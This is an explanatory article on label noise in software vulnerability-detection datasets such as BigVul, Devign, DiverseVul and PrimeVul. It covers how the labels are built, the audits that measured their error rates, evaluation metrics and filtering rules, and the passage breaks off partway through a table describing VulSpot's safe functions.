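# Label Noise and Overlapping Weakness Classes in Vulnerability Detection Datasets

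## What a vulnerability dataset contains and how a detector learns from it

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private memory or run code of their choice. Security engineers look for such flaws by reading code and running static analysis tools, which examine source code without executing it. Over the past decade, researchers have also begun training machine-learning models on many examples of vulnerable and safe code, then using them to classify code they have not seen. Such a model is called a vulnerability detector, and what it learns depends on the labels attached to its training examples.

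Most detectors take the source code of a single function and classify it as vulnerable or safe. In *Direction for Detection*, Ristea, McFadden and colleagues surveyed 87 influential papers, selected by citation counts from September 2025. They found that 86% of the papers used this yes-or-no classification, and 63% both read and labelled code function by function. Only 16 papers predicted the type of weakness, and 70 covered only C and C++.

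### From a flaw to a labelled function

Take an invented C function that copies a name out of a network packet:

```c
int read_name(char *dst, size_t cap, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    memcpy(dst, src, len);
    dst[len] = '\0';
    return 0;
}
```

The buffer `dst` has room for `cap` bytes, and `len` comes from the packet. Nothing compares the two. If a packet announces a name longer than the buffer, `memcpy` writes past the buffer's end and over whatever lies behind it. The repair adds a bounds check ahead of the copy:

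```c
    if (len >= cap)
        return -1;
```

(The check needs `>=` and not `>`, because the function also writes a closing zero byte after the name.)

If this function were in a widely used library, its flaw would probably receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which refers to one disclosed vulnerability in a particular product. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST maintains, adds data to CVE records. According to *CVEfixes* (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2021), an NVD entry contains a description, a publication date, the affected product configurations, a severity score, reference links and one or more weakness types. These types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the non-profit organisation MITRE keeps. The unrepaired `read_name` fits CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write), a label that covers every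 flaw of that kind.

Developers store their code in a version-control system such as Git, which records each change as a commit containing the lines removed, the lines added and a message explaining them. The commit that adds the bounds check is the fixing commit. Some NVD entries link to it, and that link makes it possible to turn a bug report into training data. According to *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026), most real-world datasets include every function that the fixing commit changed, with the version before the commit labeled vulnerable and the version after it labeled safe. `read_name` would supply two examples that differ by a single `if` statement.

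Real fixes are often just as small. The fix for CVE-2017-6435 only adds a NULL pointer check before a `memcpy`, and the median fix in VulSpot, Ouchebara and Dupont's dataset, changes two statements.

Most safe examples have a different origin. In VulSpot's C and C++ data, 93% of them are functions that the commit did not change in the same files as a repaired function. Nobody has checked that these functions are sound, so their label means only that no one has reported a flaw in them yet.

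### Where labels come from

*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) distinguishes four sources of labels: vulnerability databases, developers' commits, static analysis tools and synthetic programs.

Databases such as the NVD describe flaws that have already been confirmed. The datasets BigVul and CVEfixes both start from CVE records and follow their links to the code. Of the 404,454 CVE records that Ouchebara and Dupont downloaded, only 30,773, about one in thirteen, had a patch link to a commit on GitHub or the Linux kernel's own server. Coverage is also uneven across projects. The first release of CVEfixes covers 5,365 CVEs in 1,754 projects, and 973 of those CVEs are in the Linux kernel.

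Projects repair many flaws that never receive a CVE, and these repairs can be found in the commit history. For *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) took four C projects, kept the commits whose messages matched security-related words such as "injection", and had security professionals decide by hand which ones repaired a vulnerability. This took around 600 hours and sorted 48,687 commits into 23,355 fixes and 25,332 others. Because the reviewers judged whole commits, every function that a fixing commit had changed was labeled vulnerable. The team released the data for two of the projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, which later papers use under the name Devign. For *DIVERSEVUL*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) used issue trackers instead, crawling the sites of the security firm Snyk and of Red Hat to collect 7,514 commits from 797 projects.

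Static analysis takes little effort because it needs no human report of a flaw, but its warnings are unreliable. In *D2A*, Zheng, Pujar and colleagues (2021) ran the analyser Infer on the cryptographic library OpenSSL, and eight developers reviewed the 166 warnings that could bear on security and confirmed 13. The team therefore built its dataset by running Infer on six projects before and after each commit that looked like a bug fix. They counted a warning as a real flaw if it disappeared with the commit, and as a false alarm if no commit ever removed it. Merging repeats reduced some 349 million warnings to 18,653 positive and 1,276,970 negative examples. D2A's negative examples are unusual for safe code because every one of them set off a warning.

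The last source is deliberately vulnerable code. The best-known collection is the Juliet test suite, which the US National Security Agency originally developed for testing analysis tools. Version 1.3, which NIST released in October 2017, has 64,099 test cases in C and C++, and NIST's *Juliet Test Suite for C/C++* (2017) organises them under 118 CWEs. Each case follows a template. In one family in NIST's *Juliet C/C++ 1.3 with extra support*, a "bad source" fills a variable with a long string, a "good source" fills it with a short one, and a "sink" copies the string into a buffer. A numbered "flow variant" determines how the data gets from source to sink, for example through a static global variable. The labels are correct by design, but the code is less varied because thousands of cases repeat one pattern with small changes.

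Two further datasets reuse this material. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) introduced SVEN, a method for steering a code-writing model towards secure or insecure output. To train it, the researchers manually inspected commits from BigVul and two similar datasets and kept 803 vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Python, each with its repaired version. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, which merges the commits of BigVul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and CrossVul and relabels the functions under stricter rules. Because the datasets share sources, results on two of them are not always independent evidence.

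| Dataset | Year | Label source | Functions | Vulnerable | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet 1.3 (C/C++) | 2017 | Synthetic programs | 253,002 | 36.8% | Croft and colleagues |
| Devign | 2019 | Developers' commits, reviewed by hand | 27,318 | 45.6% | Croft and colleagues |
| BigVul | 2020 | CVE records | 188,636 | 5.8% | Croft and colleagues |
| D2A | 2021 | Static analysis | 1,295,623 | 1.4% | Croft and colleagues |
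| CVEfixes (C/C++ part) | 2021 | CVE records in the NVD | 168,089 | about 5% | Chen and colleagues |
| DiverseVul | 2023 | Security issue trackers | 349,437 | 5.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| SVEN | 2023 | Earlier datasets, reviewed by hand | 1,606 | 50% | *Large Language Models for Code* |
| PrimeVul | 2024 | Earlier datasets, stricter rules | 235,768 | 3.0% | Ding and colleagues |

These sizes depend on which copy of a dataset is used and what is counted. Chen and colleagues count 264,919 functions in BigVul, 40% more than Croft and colleagues, so a score "on BigVul" means little unless the paper specifies which copy it used. The D2A figure counts warnings, many of which point to the same function.

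The share of vulnerable functions in a dataset depends mostly on how the team gathered its safe code. Devign is nearly balanced because both of its classes consist of functions changed by security-related commits. BigVul also includes the unchanged functions around each repair, which lowers the share to about 6%. *An investigation of Quality Issues in Vulnerability Detection Datasets* (Guo and Bettaieb, 2023) reports a much larger imbalance, 325 safe functions for every vulnerable one, in a collection from the telephony software Asterisk.

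### Training

Zhou and colleagues put the learning task in formal terms. Each example is a pair $(c_i, y_i)$, where $c_i$ is a function and $y_i$ is its label, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. The detector $f$ returns a probability $p_i = f(c_i)$ that the function is vulnerable. Leaving aside the step in which Devign converts each function into a graph, training looks for the $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(p_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\omega(f), \qquad \mathcal{L}(p, y) = -\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big].$$

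The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The term $\omega(f)$ penalises needlessly complicated models, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

A wrong label can penalize the model for a sound prediction. Suppose the model gives a safe function a probability of 0.05. With the correct label, 0, the formula gives a loss of 0.05. If the dataset wrongly labels the function 1, the loss for the same prediction is 3.0, almost sixty times as large, and training changes the model's parameters so that similar code gets a higher probability next time. A few such errors may cancel out, but when many of them share a pattern, the model learns it.

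The form of $f$ has changed. Ristea and colleagues found that detectors mostly used recurrent networks, which read code as a sequence, up to 2020, then graph networks like Devign, with a sharp turn to language models in 2024 and 2025. Researchers often fine-tune the language models, which means they take a model already trained on large amounts of text or code, such as CodeBERT with its 125 million parameters, and continue training it on the labelled functions. A detector of weakness types usually returns one probability per class. These probabilities add up to one, so this design suits only functions with exactly one right class.

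Before training, researchers set part of the data aside. A common split puts 80% of the functions in the training set, 10% in a validation set for tuning the detector and 10% in a test set for the final score.

### Measuring a detector

Scoring starts from four counts on the test set. True positives ($TP$) are vulnerable functions that the detector flags, and false negatives ($FN$) are vulnerable functions that it misses. False positives ($FP$) are safe functions that it flags by mistake, and true negatives ($TN$) are safe functions that it passes. The usual measures are

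$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 for a perfect detector and around 0 for one whose predictions are unrelated to the labels.

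Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, is simpler than any of these metrics but close to useless when vulnerable functions are rare. If 300 of 10,000 functions (3%) are vulnerable, a program that always answers "safe" is 97% accurate but finds none of them, so its recall and F1 are both zero. A detector that catches 150 of the 300 and raises 300 false alarms has a precision of 33%, a recall of 50%, an F1 of 0.40 and an MCC of 0.39, yet its accuracy is lower, at 95.5%.

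The same thing happens on real data. PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions, so a detector that labels every function safe would be 97.3% accurate. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five language models, once on BigVul and once on PrimeVul, and tested all ten versions on this set. The most accurate version scored 97.27%, slightly below that baseline, and had an F1 of 1.94%.

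F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of vulnerable functions. A program that flags every function has learned nothing, yet it gets an F1 of about 0.63 on Devign, where 45.6% of the functions are vulnerable, and about 0.06 on a dataset where 3% are. Its MCC is 0 on both, which means no better than chance (the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0). Croft and colleagues chose MCC as their overall measure for this kind of task, but it remains rare. Of the 87 papers in the survey by Ristea and colleagues, 68 report F1, and Devign is the dataset they use most.

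### Three faults in the data

All of these measures assume that the label is correct and that the test function is new to the model. Vulnerability datasets often violate both assumptions. Labels for the type of weakness are also difficult to use because the classes can overlap.

The most direct fault is a wrong vulnerable-or-safe label. Guo and Bettaieb give an example from a dataset of the image library LibPNG, where a file named after CVE-2016-10087 is labelled vulnerable even though it already contains the NULL check that fixed the flaw. A detector that recognises the check and classifies the file as safe is marked wrong. Croft and colleagues sampled three real-world datasets and judged between 20% and 71% of the vulnerable labels inaccurate.

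Duplicate code can make test results misleading even when every label is correct. Programmers copy functions between projects, and datasets collect several versions of the same file. Two of D2A's six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, grew out of the same codebase. When one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can score well by memorizing, so its score is a poor measure of how it handles unfamiliar code. Copies may also carry opposite labels. According to Ouchebara and Dupont, these conflicts typically arise when developers later revert a fix, or when someone copies a vulnerable function elsewhere and never repairs it.

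A function correctly marked as vulnerable can still have the wrong weakness label, or a label that is only one of several defensible choices. The flaw in `read_name` fits CWE-787, a write beyond the buffer. It also fits CWE-119, a broader category for such memory errors, and CWE-20, improper input validation, which describes the missing check. All three are among the ten most frequent weakness labels in CVEfixes, where another 193 CVEs have only a note that there was too little information to classify them. If the dataset lists CWE-787 and the detector predicts CWE-119, ordinary multi-class scoring counts the prediction as an error, although both labels describe the same overflow.

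## Labelling functions from security fixes, and how many labels are wrong

Labels taken from security fixes rely on the assumption that if developers had to change a function to repair a flaw, the flaw was probably in that function. This makes it possible to label hundreds of thousands of functions without reading them, but many of the labels are wrong. Estimates of how many differ widely. Three teams checked samples of Devign by hand and accepted 80%, 47% and 24% of its vulnerable labels.

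### The standard recipe

DiverseVul is a typical example. To build it, Chen and colleagues looked at 29 websites that track security issues and kept the two with the most links to Git commits. A link under a report can lead to the commit that introduced the flaw rather than the one that fixed it, so they dropped links from comments containing "introduced" or "first included" and checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions.

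Next they extracted the C and C++ functions from the files each fix changed. They followed the labelling rule most datasets use, in which a function changed by the commit is vulnerable before it and safe after it, and an unchanged function is safe. Finally they removed exact duplicates. They processed the vulnerable functions first, so code that appeared under both labels stayed in as vulnerable.

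BigVul and CVEfixes follow nearly the same steps, but Devign took its safe functions from commits that its reviewers had judged not to be security fixes.

To see what the recipe does to a single file, suppose that the commit that repairs `read_name` touches a file with four functions in it:

| Function | What the commit does to it | Label of the old version | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
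| `read_name` | Adds the missing bounds check | Vulnerable | Yes |
| `parse_packet` | Handles the new error code from `read_name` | Vulnerable | Disputed: it calls the faulty function |
| `print_stats` | Re-indents two lines | Vulnerable | No |
| `read_title` | Nothing, although it lacks the same check | Safe | No |

Only one of the four labels is clearly right. If the report had linked to the wrong commit, there might have been none.

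### Where each step fails

The first error can occur when a vulnerability report is linked to its fix. Croft and colleagues found that most of the Chromium reports in BigVul led to the wrong code changes, because Chromium's main repository is not on GitHub. Chromium supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions, so these wrong links affect many of the dataset's labels. Chen and colleagues noticed the same problem with Chromium and Android.

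Searching commit messages for keywords causes similar errors. A commit message can contain the word "memory" even if the commit doesn't fix an unsafe memory operation. Devign's reviewers read the commits their keyword search returned, but Ding and colleagues concluded that many of the accepted commits fix no vulnerability.

Even a genuine fix may contain other changes. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) defines tangled commits as changes that address several concerns at once. Some of the other changes are trivial. One FFmpeg commit in Croft and colleagues' sample, for example, replaced a constant with an equivalent macro. Chen and colleagues found that 4% of the vulnerable labels they checked in DiverseVul were on functions where the commit had changed only the spacing.

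*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a tangled fix in the compression library zstd. The commit for CVE-2019-11922 changed four functions, and BigVul lists all four as vulnerable. Only one change, a new capacity check in `ZSTD_buildCTable`, affects how the program runs. The other three functions gained calls that write debugging messages.

Developers can also spread one fix over several commits, as *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The version after the first commit may still contain the flaw, although the recipe labels it safe.

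Clean-up edits are harder to recognise than spacing changes because they are part of the repair. Fixing a buffer overflow may require adding a buffer-size parameter to a function, and then every function that calls it has to change too. Croft and colleagues describe a Chromium flaw that occurs only if a value called `read_only` is true. The fix also replaced the harmless false values with null pointers to avoid confusion, so code that had never been at risk was labelled vulnerable.

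The safe labels have a different problem, because they rest only on the absence of a report. Croft and colleagues found functions in BigVul that were first included as safe, then included again as vulnerable after someone reported the flaw. These contradictory duplicates reveal only the flaws that were reported later. An earlier study by Croft's group found at least twice as many latent vulnerabilities as known ones in its dataset.

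Devign has a similar problem with parallel branches. The same fix may appear on two branches, and if only one of the commit messages mentions security, the other copy of the vulnerable function is labelled safe.

Even a low error rate among the safe labels matters because there are so many of them. Croft and colleagues' copy of BigVul has about 178,000 functions labelled safe and 10,900 labelled vulnerable. If 3% of the safe labels were wrong, the dataset would have about 5,300 vulnerable functions labelled safe, about half the number labelled vulnerable. An auditor who read 100 functions labelled safe and found no flaw could only just rule out an error rate that high.

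For this reason Ouchebara and Dupont record why each function in VulSpot counts as safe. Users can leave out the untouched functions and keep only the repaired ones. Repaired functions are not always safe either, and VulSpot has a separate category for those that a later CVE fix changed again.

### Croft and colleagues' audit

Croft and colleagues checked one dataset from each of the four label sources. From each dataset, they drew 70 random functions labelled vulnerable. They did not check functions labelled safe because nobody can confirm that a function has no flaw.

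Two of the researchers, each with two to five years of security experience, judged every function independently. They read the commit message and whatever else the dataset provided, such as the NVD description for BigVul or the tool's warning for D2A. Then they studied the changed lines and the rest of the function to decide whether the change was relevant to the reported flaw. If it seemed irrelevant, they searched the whole commit for the real repair. They discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.

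The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them answers yes. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two raters reached 0.627, which Croft and colleagues call moderate to strong.

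The raters judged 80% of the vulnerable labels correct in Devign, 54.3% in BigVul and 28.6% in D2A. They found no errors in Juliet, whose programs contain deliberate flaws. All of these figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because the raters counted a label as correct when they could not decide.

The wrong labels had three causes. In BigVul, 46.9% came from wrongly identified fixes, 28.1% from clean-up edits and 25% from irrelevant changes such as refactoring. In Devign, 42.9% came from irrelevant changes, 35.7% from wrongly identified fixes and 21.4% from clean-up edits. These percentages are based on only 32 wrong labels in BigVul and 14 in Devign.

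### Labels made by tools

All 50 wrong labels in the D2A sample came from wrongly identified flaws. None came from clean-up edits or irrelevant changes, because the analyser Infer flags a particular line rather than everything a commit touched. However, the flagged line is usually harmless, and more than 97% of D2A's warnings belong to Infer's least reliable class.

D2A's before-and-after comparison can still mislabel code, because a warning can disappear without a repair. Infer sometimes gives different results for the same code, especially when it runs in parallel. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran it in a single thread, which took about 12 hours for each pair of FFmpeg versions. They also rejected any warning that came back in a later version, and any whose trace did not overlap with the lines that the commit had changed. When they checked 57 examples by hand, 41 of them positive, they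 found that 53% of the labels were correct. If they had treated every warning as a real flaw, 35% would have been correct.

Farhad and Dass (2026) built *LLMVul* from 21,430 C and C++ functions that developers had written with AI assistants such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. This code has no fixing commits, so the labels come from a vote among three tools. Semgrep matches code against security rules, Flawfinder looks for calls to risky functions, and the third tool searches for 54 text patterns. Farhad and Dass label a function vulnerable if at least two tools flag it (1,540 functions) and safe if none does (17,211). They set aside the remaining 2,679, which had a single flag.

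Voting helps most when the tools make different mistakes, but all three look for dangerous calls, so one call can get two votes even if the code around it is sound. A scanner that flags every `memcpy` would flag `read_name` both before and after its repair, because the repair keeps the call. Of the 1,540 vulnerable functions, 411 carry only the general label CWE-676, use of a potentially dangerous function.

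To check the labels, Farhad and Dass each judged 100 functions from the vulnerable class. They agreed well with each other (kappa 0.79) but do not report how many of the tools' labels they upheld, so their check gives no estimate of label accuracy.

The safe labels are also doubtful. In a formal verification study by Blain and Noiseux (2026), which Farhad and Dass themselves cite, six static analysis tools together detected only 7.6% of the proven vulnerabilities in AI-written code.

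Errors in tool-made labels are also systematic, because the tools apply the same rules every time. A detector trained on these labels may learn to imitate the tools, which would raise its score on a test set labelled by the same tools.

### Stricter audits

Later auditors asked a narrower question and accepted fewer labels. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, and asked whether each function was the source of a security flaw that the commit repaired. Two researchers judged all 300 independently, with a limit of 15 minutes per function, and the work took more than 150 hours. The two agreed on 82% of the functions (kappa = 0.64).

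After discussion they accepted 39 labels in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul. Three Devign functions remained undecided. The causes of the wrong labels differed sharply between datasets:

| Cause of the wrong label | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit was not a security fix | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Edits that the real fix made necessary | 29 | 19 | 23 |
| Unrelated changes | 19 | 4 | 11 |
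| Total | 61 | 50 | 35 |

The reports used to build DiverseVul nearly always led to real fixes, and almost all of its errors come from labelling every function changed in a fix as vulnerable. Better links between reports and commits would therefore correct few of DiverseVul's errors, but they could remove about half of Devign's.

Chen and colleagues, who built DiverseVul, checked 50 of its vulnerable functions and 50 from BigVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul combined. They judged the labels correct for 60% of the DiverseVul functions and 36% of the others. BigVul had the lowest share of correct labels, at 25%, and half of the BigVul functions they checked had nothing to do with the flaw. They were comparing their own dataset with its competitors, but their 60% is close to the 65% that Risse and colleagues found independently.

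Ding and colleagues applied the same criteria, again to 50 functions per dataset, with three annotators deciding each label by majority vote. They accepted only 24% of the labels in the version of Devign from CodeXGLUE, a widely used collection of benchmarks. They accepted 94% of the labels in SVEN, a hand-checked dataset, but SVEN is small and covers only nine weakness types.

With samples this small, chance plays a large part. If auditors accept a share $\hat p$ of $n$ randomly chosen labels, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the share in the whole dataset:

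$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For the 39 correct labels out of 100 in BigVul, this is $(0.409 \pm 0.098)/1.038$, or about 30% to 49%. The table applies the formula to all the audits so far:

| Dataset | Auditors | Functions checked | Labels accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | Croft and colleagues | 70 | 54% | 43–65% |
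| BigVul | Risse and colleagues | 100 | 39% | 30–49% |
| BigVul | Chen and colleagues | about 32 | 25% | 13–42% |
| Devign | Croft and colleagues | 70 | 80% | 69–88% |
| Devign | Risse and colleagues | 100 | 47% | 38–57% |
| Devign | Ding and colleagues | 50 | 24% | 14–37% |
| DiverseVul | Risse and colleagues | 100 | 65% | 55–74% |
| DiverseVul | Chen and colleagues | 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| CVEfixes | Chen and colleagues | about 29 | 52% | 34–69% |
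| CrossVul | Chen and colleagues | about 23 | 48% | 29–67% |
| D2A | Croft and colleagues | 70 | 29% | 19–40% |
| SVEN | Ding and colleagues | 50 | 94% | 84–98% |
| Juliet | Croft and colleagues | 70 | 100% | 95–100% |

(The approximate sample sizes are the ones that Chen and colleagues' percentages imply. They add up to more than 50 because some functions belong to several datasets.)

The interval for BigVul in Chen and colleagues' audit is almost 30 points wide, so these numbers give only a rough ranking of the datasets. DiverseVul's labels do seem better than BigVul's, since both teams that checked the two datasets found a large difference. The three intervals for Devign do not overlap, which is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

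### Whether one function is enough to decide

Risse and colleagues then examined the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable and judged that none of the flaws could have been recognised from the function alone. The two researchers agreed almost perfectly on this question, with a kappa of 0.96.

One of their examples, a function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, divides by a parameter called `num_splits`. If a caller passes zero, the program crashes. Whether any caller can do so depends on code elsewhere, which may already check the value. Similarly, the overflow in `read_name` is a vulnerability only if some caller passes it an unchecked length.

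Function arguments like these accounted for 40% to 47% of the cases, depending on the dataset. In 43% to 52%, the flaw depended on what another function did or returned. The rest involved type declarations, global variables or macros, and conditions on the user's machine.

Functions labelled safe have the same problem in reverse. Risse and colleagues took 30 safe functions from each dataset and tried to write calling code that would make them vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 of the 90, so a reader who sees only one of those functions cannot tell whether it is safe. The calling code was artificial, so the 82 functions may still be safe in their own programs.

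This standard is demanding. A reviewer who sees only `read_name` cannot be certain that an attacker controls the length, but would still be right to ask for a check. A detector might similarly learn that missing checks often go with vulnerable labels. Predictions from single functions may therefore still be useful, though the finding limits how reliable they can be.

On BigVul, at least, a model can score well with features that have little to do with the flaw. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only word counts, and it reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, against 0.96 for the best published detector. On DiverseVul, the same approach reached only 0.11, against 0.48 for the best published detector.

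### Why audits of the same dataset disagree

The measured amount of label noise depends on what counts as a correct label, and the auditors used different definitions. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed code was relevant to the report or warning behind the label, without checking whether the flaw was exploitable. Risse and colleagues required the function to be the source of an actual vulnerability. Chen and colleagues and Ding and colleagues went further and rejected functions that contained only part of a flaw if a reader could not recognise the flaw in that function.

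The number of labels judged wrong also depends on how a study treats callers. Suppose `parse_packet` calls a faulty function, `read_name`, and is labelled vulnerable. Croft and colleagues found such cases ambiguous and counted the label as correct. The other three teams counted it as wrong, because repairing `read_name` is enough to make `parse_packet` safe.

The counts for Devign show how much each of these differences contributes. Croft and colleagues rejected 20% of the labels, while Risse and colleagues rejected 50% and left 3% undecided, a gap of 33 points if the undecided labels are included. Commits that fix no vulnerability account for 7% of the functions in Croft and colleagues' sample and 27% in Risse and colleagues' sample. Clean-up edits, the category that includes most callers, account for 4% and 19% respectively. Unrelated changes are slightly more common in Croft and colleagues'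 sample, at 9% compared with 4%.

About 20 of the 33 points therefore depend on whether the commit repaired a vulnerability. This is especially hard to judge in Devign because its commits have no CVE attached, so an auditor who trusts the commit message will accept many more labels than one who doubts it.

Risse and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. One is the treatment of callers. The other is that Croft and colleagues included safe functions in their sample, but this is a misreading, because that sample too contained only functions labelled vulnerable.

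There is more direct evidence for BigVul. Zhang and Chen matched the two samples and found that all 70 of Croft and colleagues' functions are among the 100 that Risse and colleagues checked. The two teams gave the same verdict on 77.1% of the 70 functions (kappa 0.55). The published agreement rates imply that Croft and colleagues accepted 38 of the 70 labels, while Risse and colleagues accepted about 26. In roughly 14 of the 16 disagreements, Croft and colleagues had accepted the label and Risse and colleagues had rejected it.

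Differing definitions explain this difference better than careless mistakes, which alone should have produced about as many disagreements in one direction as in the other. Sampling error cannot explain it, because the functions were the same.

Zhang and Chen, who test labels by running the code, use a definition that is broader in one respect. They accept a label if they can trigger any real defect in the function, even if it differs from the one in the CVE. They disagreed with Risse and colleagues on 21 BigVul functions, and in 17 of these they had confirmed a defect where the earlier team considered the function secure. For seven of the 17, Risse and colleagues had traced the reported flaw to another function in the same commit.

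The best definition depends on what the dataset is for. A detector that has to point developers to the faulty function needs labels that identify that function, so the stricter figures (about 39% for BigVul and 47% for Devign) are more useful for most of the datasets here. A team that wants to find any dangerous code might prefer the broader definition and keep a function with an unreported flaw. A comparison between two datasets is fair only if the same people judged both by the same definition.

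### A protocol for auditing labels by hand

Anyone who builds or plans to rely on a dataset can run a similar audit. These steps draw on what worked in the audits above and on what made their results hard to compare.

1. Write down what counts as a correct label before looking at any code. The definition should settle whether the function must contain the reported flaw or any real flaw, whether a caller counts, and what to do with a flaw that spans several functions.

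2. Draw functions at random from the vulnerable class. Pick them one by one and not commit by commit, because functions from the same commit tend to be right or wrong together. A sample of 100 gives a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, and a margin of 5 points takes about 385 functions. At Risse and colleagues' pace of half an hour per function, the larger sample would take more than 190 hours.

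3. Draw a separate sample from the safe class and report it separately. Auditors can find flaws in it but cannot prove that there are none, so the result is a minimum error rate. Start with untouched functions in files that had a security fix, since those are the labels that rest on the least evidence.

4. Collect the same material for every function: the vulnerability report, the commit message and full diff, the function before and after the change, its callers, and any discussion in the issue tracker. The function alone will rarely be enough.

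5. Have at least two people judge each function without seeing each other's answers. Ask them first whether the commit repairs a security flaw, then whether this function is at fault. For tangled commits it helps to go line by line and mark which changes contribute to the repair, as Herbold and colleagues did for ordinary bug fixes.

6. Allow "undecided" as an answer and set a time limit. When reporting the result, count the undecided cases first as wrong and then as correct. For Devign in Risse and colleagues' audit, this gives a range of 47% to 50%.

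7. Calculate kappa from the independent answers, before any discussion. Then settle the disagreements by consensus or with a third person's vote. A low kappa often means that the definition is unclear, in which case the team should revise it and judge the functions again.

8. Report the share of labels upheld, its 95% interval and the number of errors from each cause. Publish every verdict with a short explanation and an identifier for the function. Zhang and Chen could compare the BigVul audits function by function only because both earlier teams had released their individual labels.

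## Filtering labels with rules and language models

Checking a dataset of 7,000 vulnerable functions by hand would take about 3,500 hours at half an hour per function, so most dataset builders filter out doubtful labels automatically. Some apply fixed rules to the fixing commit and the CVE record, while others use a language model to judge whether each change repairs a vulnerability. All of these filters also discard some real vulnerabilities.

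### PrimeVul's two rules

In PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues count a changed function as vulnerable only if it meets at least one of two rules:

- One-function rule: the commit changed no other function.
- NVD rule: the CVE description in the NVD names the function, or it names the function's file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

If no function in a commit qualifies, they drop the whole commit. Otherwise, the repaired versions of the qualifying functions become safe examples, along with the functions the commit left unchanged.

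Three members of the team checked 50 functions labeled by each rule. They accepted 86% of the labels from the one-function rule and 92% of those from the NVD rule. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 74–93% and 81–97%, so these samples are too small to show that the NVD rule is better.

The one-function rule works because clean-up edits and unrelated changes usually come with changes to other functions. These edits cause most of the wrong labels in BigVul and DiverseVul. The rule cannot catch a commit that fixes no vulnerability if the commit changes only one function. Many of the Chromium and Android commits that Chen and colleagues saw in BigVul fix no vulnerability.

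The rules reduce coverage. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions from 6,827 commits, an average of 1.02 per commit, so flaws that developers repaired in several functions are almost absent. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) describes one such flaw, CVE-2025-37777, a use-after-free (the program uses memory it has already released). Its fix changes two functions in two files. Neither function meets the one-function rule, so they can enter a dataset like PrimeVul only if the CVE description names them or their files.

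DiverseVul alone has 18,945 functions labelled vulnerable, and two audits found 60% and 65% of the sampled labels correct, which suggests 11,400 to 12,300 real vulnerabilities. PrimeVul has about 6,000 to 6,400, even though it draws on DiverseVul and three other datasets. Removing duplicates explains some of the gap, but as a rough estimate, PrimeVul's rules probably discard about half of the real vulnerabilities, or more.

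### VulSpot's confidence tiers

Ouchebara and Dupont use similar rules in VulSpot, released in November 2026, but they grade the labels and let users decide which ones to keep. Each vulnerable function belongs to one of three tiers:

| Tier | Condition | Share in C/C++ | Share in all 21 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The commit changed no other function, or the CVE description names this one | 81% | 61% |
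| Medium | The commit touched several files but changed no other function in this one | 17% | 36% |
| Low | The commit changed other functions in the same file, and its message names this one | 3% | 3% |

The high tier's rules are close to PrimeVul's. The medium tier adds functions that PrimeVul drops because the CVE description doesn't mention their file, so both functions in the fix for CVE-2025-37777 would get at least a medium label.

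If a commit changed several functions in a file, VulSpot does not label any of them as vulnerable unless the CVE description or commit message names it. It never labels functions in test or fuzzing files as vulnerable.

The Linux kernel supplies 75% of the vulnerable C/C++ functions and accounts for much of the high tier's large size. In a second version of the dataset, which caps the number of recent kernel CVEs, the kernel's share is 30% and the high tier shrinks to 67%. If the kernel functions in the two versions are alike, about 89% of kernel functions are in the high tier, compared with 58% of the others. Keeping only the high tier would therefore raise the kernel's share from 75% to about 82%.

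VulSpot's safe functions fall into four groups:

| Kind of safe function | Meaning | Share in C/C++ | Share in all 21 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
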